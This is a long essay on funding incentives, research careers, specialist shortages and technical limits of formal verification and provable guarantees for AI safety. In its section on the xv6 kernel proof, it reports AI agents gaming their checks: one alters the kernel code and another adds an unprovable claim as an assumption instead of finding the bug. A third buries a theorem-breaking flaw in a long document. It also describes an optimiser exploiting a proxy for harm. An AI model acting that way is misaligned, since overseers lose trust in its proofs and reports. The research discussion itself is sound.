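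Programmers now use AI to write large amounts of code, and they often cannot tell whether it contains a bug. In *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, Matt Kraning of Menlo Ventures, which led Axiom's latest funding round, calls this the biggest problem with using AI to write code. A company loses its own money when a bug makes its product fail, so it has reason to pay for a proof that the bug is absent.

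The same customers existed before the recent AI boom. Chip designers have long used formal verification, since a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive to correct. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic extended its system to chip designs and C software in October 2026. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said the system had rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. Lanyon AI (2026) is targeting aerospace and nuclear energy, where mistakes are also expensive. In its system, a language model writes a formal specification, and conventional software then turns that into code and a proof together. If the proof fails, the system produces no code.

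A supplier can also avoid the free-rider problem. In the earlier illustration, a company that spent $100 million developing the method could charge each of the five labs $40 million for it. The company would make a profit of $100 million, and each lab would still be $20 million better off, leaving aside the delay. This works only if the labs cannot copy the method. Axiom and Harmonic can keep their trained models private and sell access. A theorem showing when training produces honest AI would be much harder to sell, because a buyer would want to read the proof before relying on it and could then use the result without paying.

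Investors therefore have good reason to fund artefact guarantees and little reason to fund alignment theory. Their interest is limited even for software because, as the New York Times report notes, correctness is harder to define for something like a social media service than for a mathematical problem. Commercial money will go first to products with short specifications and expensive failures. Very little is likely to fund work on bounding the behaviour of a general AI model, for which nobody has yet written an adequate specification.

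### The case for spending on other safety work

Many people at the labs would say they neglect guarantees because other safety work does more good today. This view gained some support in 2026, when ordinary tests found the problems that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring can also alert staff to a model's misbehaviour while it is happening. A researcher working on testing or monitoring could improve a product that people would use within months, while one working on certificates would probably be improving an image classifier.

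The labs' publications also fit this view. Labs have published 19 papers on interpretability, even though rivals can copy that research. They seem willing to pay for shared knowledge when they expect it to be useful soon.

Guarantees would be most valuable for rare harms, where monitoring and testing are weakest. Delaney and colleagues point out that labs currently judge a model safe if they look for dangerous behaviour and don't find it, which is poor evidence about such harms.

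How much a lab should spend on guarantees then depends heavily on how likely the guarantees are to succeed. In the illustration, success was certain. If the chance is one in four, the $100 million method has an expected value of only $15 million to each lab, or $75 million to all five. Even if the labs could share the cost perfectly and suffered no delay, they would be right to turn it down, because they need a chance of at least one in three to break even.

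The public could still have reason to pay. Suppose success would also prevent $1 billion of expected harm to people outside the companies. With a one-in-four chance of success, the total expected benefit is $325 million, more than three times the cost of the research. With a one-in-100 chance, it is only $13 million, and the money would be better spent on monitoring.

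## Why university researchers are drawn to other work

Research that companies will not fund falls largely to universities, where researchers have more freedom to choose their topics. AI safety funders have limited influence on those choices. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, reports that only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. The search probably missed some links, but most people who write safety papers seem to respond to the ordinary academic pressures to publish regularly and be cited.

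### A doctoral student's choice

A student with four years of funding can either study how a current language model behaves or try to prove a bound on how often an AI system fails. Researchers seldom publish how long their projects took, so grant lengths are the best guide. AI Forge, which mostly suits empirical work, funds projects for up to a year, while the National Science Foundation's archived programme funded its smaller projects for three years. The table shows an illustrative division of those totals into stages, in months.

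| Stage | Empirical study | Guarantee project |
|---|---|---|
| Design the test, or write the world model and specification | 2 | 8 |
| Run the experiments, or find a proof | 5 | 18 |
| Build a tool and try it out | – | 5 |
| Write the paper | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 36 |

The student would have a first result after about seven months in one case and 26 months in the other. Experiments can also be cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that it reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Sending it 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and getting a 1,000-token answer to each would cost about $110.

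In four years, a student has time for four empirical studies but only one guarantee project. If every project has a 60% chance of producing a publishable paper, the chance that all four studies fail is 0.4^4, or about 2.6%, while the chance that the single guarantee project fails is 40%. Even if the guarantee project were 90% likely to succeed, a student who chose it would be about four times as likely to finish without a publishable paper as one who chose the four studies. A cautious student might therefore choose empirical studies even if guarantee projects were no harder.

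An experiment that finds no effect may still provide a useful measurement, but a student who cannot find a proof has learned much less, because the theorem may be false or the student may have missed the argument. If the student finds a counterexample instead, it settles the question and may be worth publishing.

Rejection is another risk. The three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accept 20–30% of the papers they receive. The guarantee paper in the table is ready in month 32, which leaves time for about four rounds of review before the money runs out. If each round has a 25% chance of acceptance, there is a 32% chance that reviewers turn the paper down all four times. A student who submits a first paper in month eight has much longer to improve it.

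An assistant professor at an American university usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post, which is enough time for two guarantee projects in a row. Professors can also run several projects at once through their students, so one slow project is less risky for them. But each student still faces the choice in the table, and a professor who wants students to find jobs may steer them towards quicker work.

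Empirical work has its own drawback, because the models it studies go out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 (Prothom Alo, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*) and K3.1 Pro in October. A student who began a 12-month study of K3 at its launch would have been about three months into it when K3.1 Pro came out. A theorem about a whole class of systems would not go out of date in this way, although a proof about one network would.

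### What researchers publish

AI safety has become a much more popular research subject, but very little of the growth is in theoretical work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used an AI model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 37 of the 2,182 safety papers were about agent foundations, the category that covers alignment theory. The LessWrong post used a similar method on papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and counted 27 such papers out of 2,328.

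Silva's yearly percentages imply that the number of papers on alignment theory rose from about six in 2020 to eight in 2025, while the number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282. Almost everyone who joined the AI safety field worked on something other than theory, though the theorists did not leave. Interpretability, training methods for alignment, and red-teaming together account for 72% of the safety papers.

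These counts leave out most verification of neural networks, because Silva put it in a separate category for reliability. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a broader definition of safety and is based on a full reading of each paper. Of 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, about 10% presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, typically for verification. The search ended in November 2023, before most of the recent growth, so the share may be lower now.

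Estimates of safety's share vary just as widely. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) drew on 1,178 papers about risk and reliability from a set of 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%. ETO, a group that tracks scientific publishing, used a trained classifier to search a far larger collection of articles for *Still a drop in the bucket* and put safety at about 2% of AI research.

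| Papers examined | Period | Share on safety | Share of safety papers on theory or proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69,290 at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 0.5%, rising to 6.4% | 1.7% |
| 55,794 at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 0.3%, rising to 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 9,439 on generative AI | 2020 to March 2025 | 12% | not given |
| AI articles with English abstracts | 2018–2023 | about 2% | not given |
| 383 on safety | to November 2023 | all | about 10% |

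The number of theory papers has grown in AI research as a whole. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Purely theoretical papers fell from 10% of the total in 2014 to 6% in 2024, but the total grew tenfold, so their number rose from about 120 to about 720. Many researchers still prove theorems about machine learning, but few of those theorems are about alignment.

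Reviewers don't seem to be keeping theory out either. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors described 9% of submissions as mainly theoretical, and Coakley and colleagues classified 10.3% of the accepted papers that way. The two figures come from different methods, but a strong bias against theory would probably still have shown up. The student's calculation is therefore a more likely explanation than hostile reviewers, at least for theory in general.

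### Two research communities

People who work on guarantees belong to two communities that judge results differently. Formal-methods researchers care most about soundness, meaning that a tool never claims to have proved something false. Machine-learning researchers usually want a method that works well on a large model, even if it sometimes fails.

An annual contest in verifying neural networks, held in July 2026 alongside a formal-methods conference in Lisbon, shows the difference. A tool earns ten points for a correct answer and none if it gives up, but loses 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It must therefore get 15 of every 16 answers right to break even. A tool that got nine out of ten right would lose 60 points for every ten answers, whereas a language model that got 90%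 on a hard exam might lead its field.

The organisers run all the tools themselves, and in 2026 they began requiring inputs offered as counterexamples to meet the stated conditions exactly. They had previously accepted tiny violations to allow for rounding errors, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another found a "counterexample" just outside the permitted range.

Alignment researchers rarely face checks like these. In the pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), no paper on interpretability or on training with human feedback included a worst-case evaluation, and no paper of any kind had independent verification. The evidence is only from a pilot, but it suggests that researchers who move from one community to the other have to learn new standards as well as new techniques.

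Soundness has so far been easiest to achieve on small systems. One of the contest's regular test problems is ACAS Xu, a set of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 artificial neurons and five outputs, with about 13,300 adjustable parameters in total. Researchers have proved that most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 210 million times as many as one of these networks.

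Machine-learning researchers have certified much larger networks by designing them to be certifiable. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained an image classifier with up to two billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about 1,400 times that size. But their guarantee is much narrower, since it covers only tiny changes to an image. Researchers can therefore prove meaningful properties of a small controller or modest ones of a large classifier, but neither result establishes much about a frontier model.

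This makes it harder to choose a conference. A formal-methods reviewer may admire the proof about ACAS Xu, while a machine-learning reviewer may ask whether the method works on anything people now use. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), an analysis of conference papers, finds that NeurIPS leans towards large experiments and ICML towards precise analysis, but the differences are small. Papers that test an assumption make up 56% of ICML papers and 52% of papers elsewhere.

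Some people publish in both verification and machine learning. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a report on that year's contest, cites two papers due to appear at NeurIPS, one on producing proofs that a separate program can check and the other on verifying a network piece by piece. A student who makes verification faster or more general may therefore have a choice of conferences.

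### Citations

There is good evidence on citations for AI safety research in general, but not for research on quantitative guarantees. ETO found that the average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. ETO used a very broad definition of safety, and the gap may partly reflect who writes the papers. According to ETO's *AI safety*, safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at Carnegie Mellon University averaged 90 citations, while those with an author at the Technical University of Munich averaged 28.

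The choice of conference may also affect how often a paper is cited. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that language-processing papers at general machine-learning conferences received about 75% more citations than the most similar papers at specialist conferences in the same year. If the same were true of verification, a paper that would get 20 citations at a formal-methods conference would get 35 at NeurIPS. Nobody seems to have tested this, and language processing is a much larger field with closer ties to machine learning.

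Papers with public code also have more than twice as many citations on average as those without, according to *Position* (2026), which covers five conferences from 2021 to 2025. This may be because better papers are more likely to come with code. If code does attract citations, verification researchers can benefit by releasing their tools, but pure theorists have nothing similar to release.

### When guarantees pay off sooner

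Work on guarantees can produce several papers along the way, rather than one theorem after three years. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 contest, grew out of a series of methods, and Ladner and colleagues list seven that have their own names and papers. Each made the bounds tighter or extended them to more kinds of network. A student who joins a group developing such a tool can publish improvements like these, which removes much of the risk in the earlier calculation.

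The contest also gives quick feedback. The organisers invited entries in February and presented the results on 24 July, so a team with a working tool could get an independent comparison in less than six months. Tools earn as many points for finding a counterexample as for a proof, so a team's effort isn't wasted if a property turns out to be false. But these advantages apply to problems that other people have already specified, and don't help a student trying to define what it would mean for a language model to be safe.

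Some theoretical work is also well known. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to choose representative papers on each of eight kinds of risk. Both papers chosen for undesirable behaviour were theoretical: one on whether a rational AI agent would accept correction, and the other on what happens when an agent can change its own code. However, that category had the fewest papers, so there was less competition to be chosen.

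The largest rewards tend to come late or go to people who are already famous. Shafi Goldwasser shared the 2012 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for work on the theory of cryptography that began in the early 1980s. Jacob Tsimerman quickly found money for a new institute, but he had already won the Fields Medal for work in pure mathematics. Such examples also leave out theorists whose ideas came to nothing, so they are a poor guide to a student's chances.

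### Faster proofs and more papers

AI could shorten the wait for a theoretical result. In the earlier table, finding the proof takes 18 of the 36 months. If AI cut this to three months, the project would take 21 months and the student could attempt two. With a 60% chance of success each time, the risk of finishing with nothing would fall from 40% to 16%.

Experiments are also getting faster. If AI reduced the five months of experiments to one, each study would take eight months and the student could complete six. On average, empirical work would then produce three times as many papers as guarantee research, instead of four. AI would make guarantee research a safer choice, but empirical work would still lead to publication sooner.

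Resolution's week-long project to formalise a known theorem is some evidence that the time needed for formal proofs is falling this fast. Proving a new result about AI safety is harder because researchers first have to decide what to prove and which assumptions are realistic. In the illustration, they make most of those decisions in the first eight months, a period the calculation leaves unchanged.

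The same tools are increasing the number of papers. arXiv, the website where AI researchers commonly post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice the number for September 2024 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold over the same two years.

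On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it works out how to deal with AI-assisted research. Papers that the moderators reject count towards the limit. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so members of large groups can take turns uploading, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

The limit of 24 papers a year is unlikely to affect the student's choice directly, since either plan would produce far fewer. The growth in submissions could matter more. A student with one careful theorem may look unproductive beside others with ten papers, unless hiring committees respond to the growth by giving less weight to paper counts.

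Computer-checked proofs could become more attractive in these conditions. A reviewer can run a program to confirm that such a proof is valid, whereas repeating an experiment takes time and money. But the program would also accept a correct proof of a trivial theorem, so reviewers would still have to judge whether the result matters.

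## The shortage of people who can do the work

A researcher willing to spend three years on a guarantee may still lack the skills to produce one, because a project on system guarantees usually needs four kinds of expertise. For an AI that balances supply and demand on a power grid, an electrical engineer has to describe how the grid behaves and fails. Someone trained in probability or control theory has to choose a certificate that suits a system with random disturbances. A machine-learning researcher has to train the controller, and often the certificate too. A proof engineer, who specialises in writing proofs that a computer can check, has to turn all of this into formal statements and prove them.

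Universities teach these subjects in separate departments, and each takes years to learn. The subjects also use different mathematics. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to handle systems that combine digital control, continuous physical processes, chance and neural networks. Engineers describe physical motion with differential equations and random events with Markov processes, and few people are fluent in all the mathematics such systems require.

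A team can divide the work, but mistakes are likely where one member's knowledge stops. The electrical engineer might say that the grid's frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The proof engineer then needs to know where on the grid to measure it, how long to average it for, and whether a dip lasting a tenth of a second counts as a violation, but might not know enough about grids to ask.

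### How many specialists there are, and what they earn

In December 2025 Kleppmann estimated that maybe a few hundred people worldwide could write a proof about something as large as an operating system kernel, and called this a "wild guess". If there are 300, one in ten of them also understands control theory, and one in ten of those can train neural networks, then three people have all three skills. These proportions are invented, and people who learn one of these subjects are probably more likely than average to learn another, but the pool still shrinks quickly with each added requirement.

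The usual training for this work is a doctorate. Tools that automate part of the work have not removed the need for that training, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges. When the Dafny verifier gets stuck, the programmer has to supply hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a piece of code repeats. For a program that adds up a list, the invariant is that after i steps the running total equals the sum of the first i numbers. That invariant is easy to find, but those for a real program can be very hard, and most software developers have never had to write one.

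Few people have trained for this work, partly because there were few jobs. Kleppmann points out that for most software, bugs have been expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that users bear much of that cost. Demand is now rising quickly. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, lists the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies building AI to verify software. ARIA's cybersecurity call needs only six to 24 people for its three to six blue teams, but it must compete for them with all of these companies.

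Salary figures for this speciality are hard to find, but ARIA's call gives a rough idea of what a funder will pay. A blue team that has a £3 million award and uses its full computing allowance over eight sprints would have about £1.4 million left for two to four people over 64 weeks. That is about £285,000 a year per person for a team of four, or twice that for a team of two, but salaries would be lower because the money also has to cover overheads and any profit. Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, but says it will not match the shares that frontier labs give their staff.

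### The labour in seL4

The best-known measure of how much work proof takes comes from seL4, the operating system kernel that protected DARPA's helicopter. By 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and Kleppmann reports that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of code. Another figure, about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, is a little higher, but both amount to between two and three person-years per thousand lines.

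Other landmark proofs were also long. Dafny reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Georges Gonthier's computer-checked proof that four colours are enough to tell neighbouring regions apart on any flat map (the four-colour theorem) is about 60,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

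Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. One reason is that the parts of a kernel share data. The kernel works only if certain facts about that data always hold, for example that the kernel never gives the same piece of memory to two programs. Every function that touches the data has to preserve every such fact. A kernel with 100 functions and 50 facts has up to 5,000 combinations to check. If a kernel twice the size has twice as many of each, it has up to 20,000. Most combinations are trivial, but people still have to find the ones that are not.

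If a proof engineer discovers late in a project that one of the facts is too weak, the proofs of all the functions that rely on it may need repair. This is one reason engineers who use formal proof prefer to verify a small kernel and use it to isolate everything else, as DARPA's researchers did with the helicopter's camera software.

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

In 2026 two MIT researchers did a project similar to seL4 with the help of AI agents. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes their proof about xv6, a small kernel that students use to learn how operating systems work. They needed 102 days, including the time to build their framework. The table is based on the assumption that both worked on it throughout.

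| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Labour per 1,000 lines of code | 28 person-months | 1 person-month |

The comparison is loose because the two teams proved different things. The xv6 theorem covers several processors running at once and power failures at any moment, but it does not show that one program cannot leak information to another, or that the system will ever produce output. Still, a roughly 28-fold fall in labour is far too large to be explained by the difference in scope. Maintenance also takes less work than it used to. Recompiling the kernel after a change can break proofs throughout the project, and an agent could repair them within several hours.

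Mathematics shows a similar fall. Anthropic expected a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years, but its AI agents finished in 11 days with only occasional high-level guidance from people, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded once they had a shared map showing which theorems depended on which, so they could see what to prove next.

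But the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was already known, and it fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The researchers who verified xv6 had to work out for themselves what to prove, and their prompts to the agents came to about three times the length of their paper.

Most of those instructions were about design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents good at completing proofs but "not at all good at" introducing suitable abstractions. On the file system, for instance, the agents reasoned directly about the contents of disk blocks, and their specifications became too long and fragile to finish. The researchers made them describe files and directories instead, and the proofs then succeeded. The agents also needed help to work out which part of the kernel controlled which data at each moment. Several times an agent spent days producing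 theorems without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard its work and start again with a more precise request.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, showed that Claude can write proofs about software when the specification is easy to write. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, the shared components programmers use to build larger programs. An entry point is a place where outside data reaches the library.

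Many libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs about the compiled machine code. Rocq, an independent proof checker, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and wrote a proof for the corrected version.

A typical result has this form:

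for every input x of at most N bytes, the test program does not crash with a memory error when it runs on x

Fuzz tests cannot establish this. Even a 20-byte input has more than 10^48 possible values, and a tester who tried a billion every second for a century would test only about 3 × 10^18. Claude found a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

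Each proof shows that the probability of the harm is zero, within certain limits. The input can't exceed a maximum size, N, which Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, describes as a set size. The program must also do one thing at a time, contain all the library code it uses, and run on a RISC-V processor under a modelled version of Linux. A company that uses one of these libraries on an Intel server gets no formal guarantee, although it benefits from any bug fixes Claude made.

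The proofs also don't show that the library does its job. A decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square would satisfy the specification as long as it never crashed. This limited specification let the project cover so many libraries, because "does not crash" means much the same for all of them and nobody had to decide what each one was for.

Theorem's *lf-lean* turns the same idea into a method. A person writes one program that generates the specifications for a whole class of tasks, so the amount of human checking stays constant however many tasks there are. Theorem applied this to translating proofs from Rocq to Lean, where the specification is always that the translation must mean the same as the original. It reports working 350 times faster than people could by hand. At that rate, the 20 person-years for seL4 would shrink to three weeks, but no generator could have supplied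 seL4's specification, because someone first had to decide what the kernel should do.

### What remains scarce

Suppose the specification and world model take 20% of the labour on a project and the proof takes 80%. If AI cuts the labour for the proof by a factor of 28, the labour for the whole project falls only by a factor of about four. The specification and world model then account for 87% of the remaining labour, so more AI help with the proof would save very little.

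An experiment by Anthropic shows how much a good specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of a rule the program should follow. In one method, the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct. It found eight of the bugs when it had to work out the rule itself, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule.

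But models are getting better at working out the rules. When they reviewed the code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, since newer models could recall most of the bugs made public before 2025. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the number found still rose from zero to five.

So AI may also reduce the shortage of people who can write specifications for ordinary software, where the code and its documentation contain many clues to what the programmer wanted. There are fewer clues to how much risk of a blackout the public should accept, or what counts as safe behaviour by a general-purpose AI.

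Errors in a world model can also be hard to find. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an official description of RISC-V processors, and they discovered a bug in it because they could not complete one of their proofs. But many errors in a world model make a proof easier. If a model of a power grid leaves out the possibility that two lines fail in the same storm, the controller's job looks simpler and the proof is more likely to succeed. The proof checker will not detect the omission, so an engineer who knows about storms has to notice it.

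In the xv6 project, an agent proved that the file system would survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that the computer started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. Under that assumption a crash could do no lasting damage, so the theorem was worthless. The agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

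Agents also took shortcuts when a proof was difficult. One function in xv6 could not be proved correct because another function contained a bug. An agent altered the kernel's code on one attempt instead of finding the bug, and on another it added what it could not prove as an assumption. The researchers caught the new assumption because they had set up an automatic report of every assumption the final theorem depended on.

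Such a report makes reviewing assumptions much quicker, but it cannot cover everything. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model gave a particular reply. It exists as a research paper, a formal description in Lean and a working program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that all three match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

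The proof software may be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug that made Lean appear to accept a bogus proof of the theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which a data-compression program with a valid proof relied on. Both faults were in places a proof's writer would not normally check, and finding them took people who understood the tools as well as the theorem.

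Some proofs are difficult even with a clear specification. A public contest to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language had to leave out more than 9,600 functions that work on many types of data, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. Nobody has yet solved the contest's challenges on certain code that several processors run at once. The xv6 project shows that proofs about such code are possible, but it had two experts to design them.

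### How funders recruit

Higher pay is the simplest way to attract specialists. Resolution's salaries should appeal to a mathematician who would otherwise stay at a university. They should appeal less to someone with an offer from a frontier lab, where shares could be worth more than the salary.

Residencies require a smaller commitment. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute's visiting professors can spend a semester on the subject and then return to their permanent posts. Jackson reports that the institute is recruiting from physics and computer science as well as mathematics. A semester is probably long enough for a good mathematician to learn the main open problems, though not to solve many of them. Residencies may also be a poor way to recruit proof engineers or control theorists, who would need a system to work on as well as a seminar.

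Funders can also bring together people with different skills. DARPA's HACMS programme paired tool-builders with Boeing's engineers, and the UK AI Security Institute gave shortlisted applicants a research sponsor. This makes better use of existing specialists, since a proof engineer doesn't have to become an expert on helicopters. The £18 million award that ARIA cancelled would have been a larger test, because the winner would have had to assemble machine-learning researchers and verification specialists in one new organisation.

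### New specialists or the same ones

Large grants have so far moved many people who already worked in or near the field. Resolution began with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus. Clark Barrett, a verification specialist at Stanford, is now also co-chief executive of &Truth. Most of the extra money ARIA gave to mathematics for safe AI in spring 2026 also went to groups it already funded.

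Funding a researcher's move can still be worthwhile. A theorist who joins Resolution from a frontier lab's product team adds a full-time researcher to the field, while one who joins from another safety group adds only whatever extra they achieve with better colleagues and more computing power. If Resolution hired 60 people, 20 of them from other safety groups, the field would gain at most 40 researchers.

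Hiring professors away from universities can reduce the supply of new specialists, because professors train them. If a professor who trains one specialist every two years leaves for six years, the field loses three, unless the university appoints a replacement in the same subject. A residency avoids most of this loss. If ten of 30 visitors each went home and supervised one student on AI guarantees, the field would gain ten specialists.

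But a student who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2031, well after ARIA's programme ends and possibly after very powerful AI arrives, which Resolution expects within a few years. Until then, nearly all the new people will have to come from other fields.

AI may ease this shortage. If agents can write the proofs, a funder could look for electrical engineers who can state precisely what a grid must do, instead of the much smaller number who can also write proofs. ARIA is paying for software to help such engineers write and check specifications. There is still little evidence that they could manage without an expert, since the xv6 project depended on two people who knew both operating systems and formal proof. A useful trial would give the same agents to a team of grid engineers with a few months' training, then ask experienced proof engineers to look for mistakes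 in the team's specifications.

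## Doubts that guarantees can be achieved, and how funders act on them

Training more specialists will help only if the guarantees they work on are possible. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that they are, and that proof is the only sure way to control AI whose general abilities match or exceed a person's. In their plan, a DNA synthesiser, a drone or an AI chip would contain secure hardware that checks a proof attached to each job and blocks the job if the check fails. Even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem, so nobody would have to trust the AI that designed the job.

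Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* are two well-known replies from people who use or admire formal methods but think these methods can't do all that this plan requires.

### Harm that nobody can define

A computer can check a proof with little computation, but someone first has to write the theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI-designed biological molecules to be provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He estimates that biologists do not understand about 40% of human RNA. Unless they can define a harmless sequence, nobody can prove that a particular sequence is harmless.

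The difficulty is not confined to biology. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* separates two things that people might want to prove about a program:

- security: for every input x, the program does what its specification requires
- harmlessness: for every system Z that the program can reach, the program does Z no harm

A programmer who wants to prove that a program is secure has the whole program to work with. Proving that it is harmless would also require a description of every server it might affect, including bugs that nobody has found. For example, a series of ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in a database server on the other side of the world. The programmer could forbid all contact with the outside world, but few people would want the resulting program.

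Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. Young shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is a weaker objection than the missing definition, because it concerns the hardest cases. Verifying common kinds of neural network is also NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, but tools still settle many useful cases.

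The main reply is to start with properties that are easy to define. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is simple to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make pathogens on a given list. A machine can compare an order with the list, but an attacker might design a pathogen that is not on it.

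Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, an engineer can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. They also expect AI to help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can choose between them.

They concede that a measurable stand-in for harm may fail once an AI starts optimising for it. For example, if a specification limits the number of customers whose meters report a power cut, a controller could meet the limit by cutting off customers whose meters are broken. In ordinary operation the reported number might closely match the true one, so nobody would notice the flaw until a powerful optimiser exploited it.

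Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal account of what the AI should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. This is only partly convincing, because a proof requires defining harm first, while testers can often recognise a harmful answer without a definition.

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from attack by AI. The critics agreed that this would be useful, but one replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. The objection is therefore a minor problem for artefact guarantees, which people can write one component at a time. It is much more serious for system guarantees about general-purpose AI, which require a definition of harm that covers almost everything the AI might do.

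### When the world model is wrong

Even a perfect specification is useful only with a good enough description of the world. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even if they had one, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have well-tested models built on them. Another participant answered that someone who knew only the fundamental laws, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict in practice how it freezes under pressure. Engineers choose their approximations by experiment and leave large safety margins for effects they cannot model. Complete laws are therefore not much help to someone who needs a model a computer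 can use.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues more generally that a formal description of the world is itself a model, so proving something about it can narrow the gap between model and reality but cannot show that the gap has closed. The world also changes, so a power grid model that was accurate last year may be wrong after many people in a city buy electric cars. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that the framework only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

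Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so other people can challenge them. They would also include uncertainty in the model. Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so the model could list a range of things people might do, and the proof would have to cover all of them.

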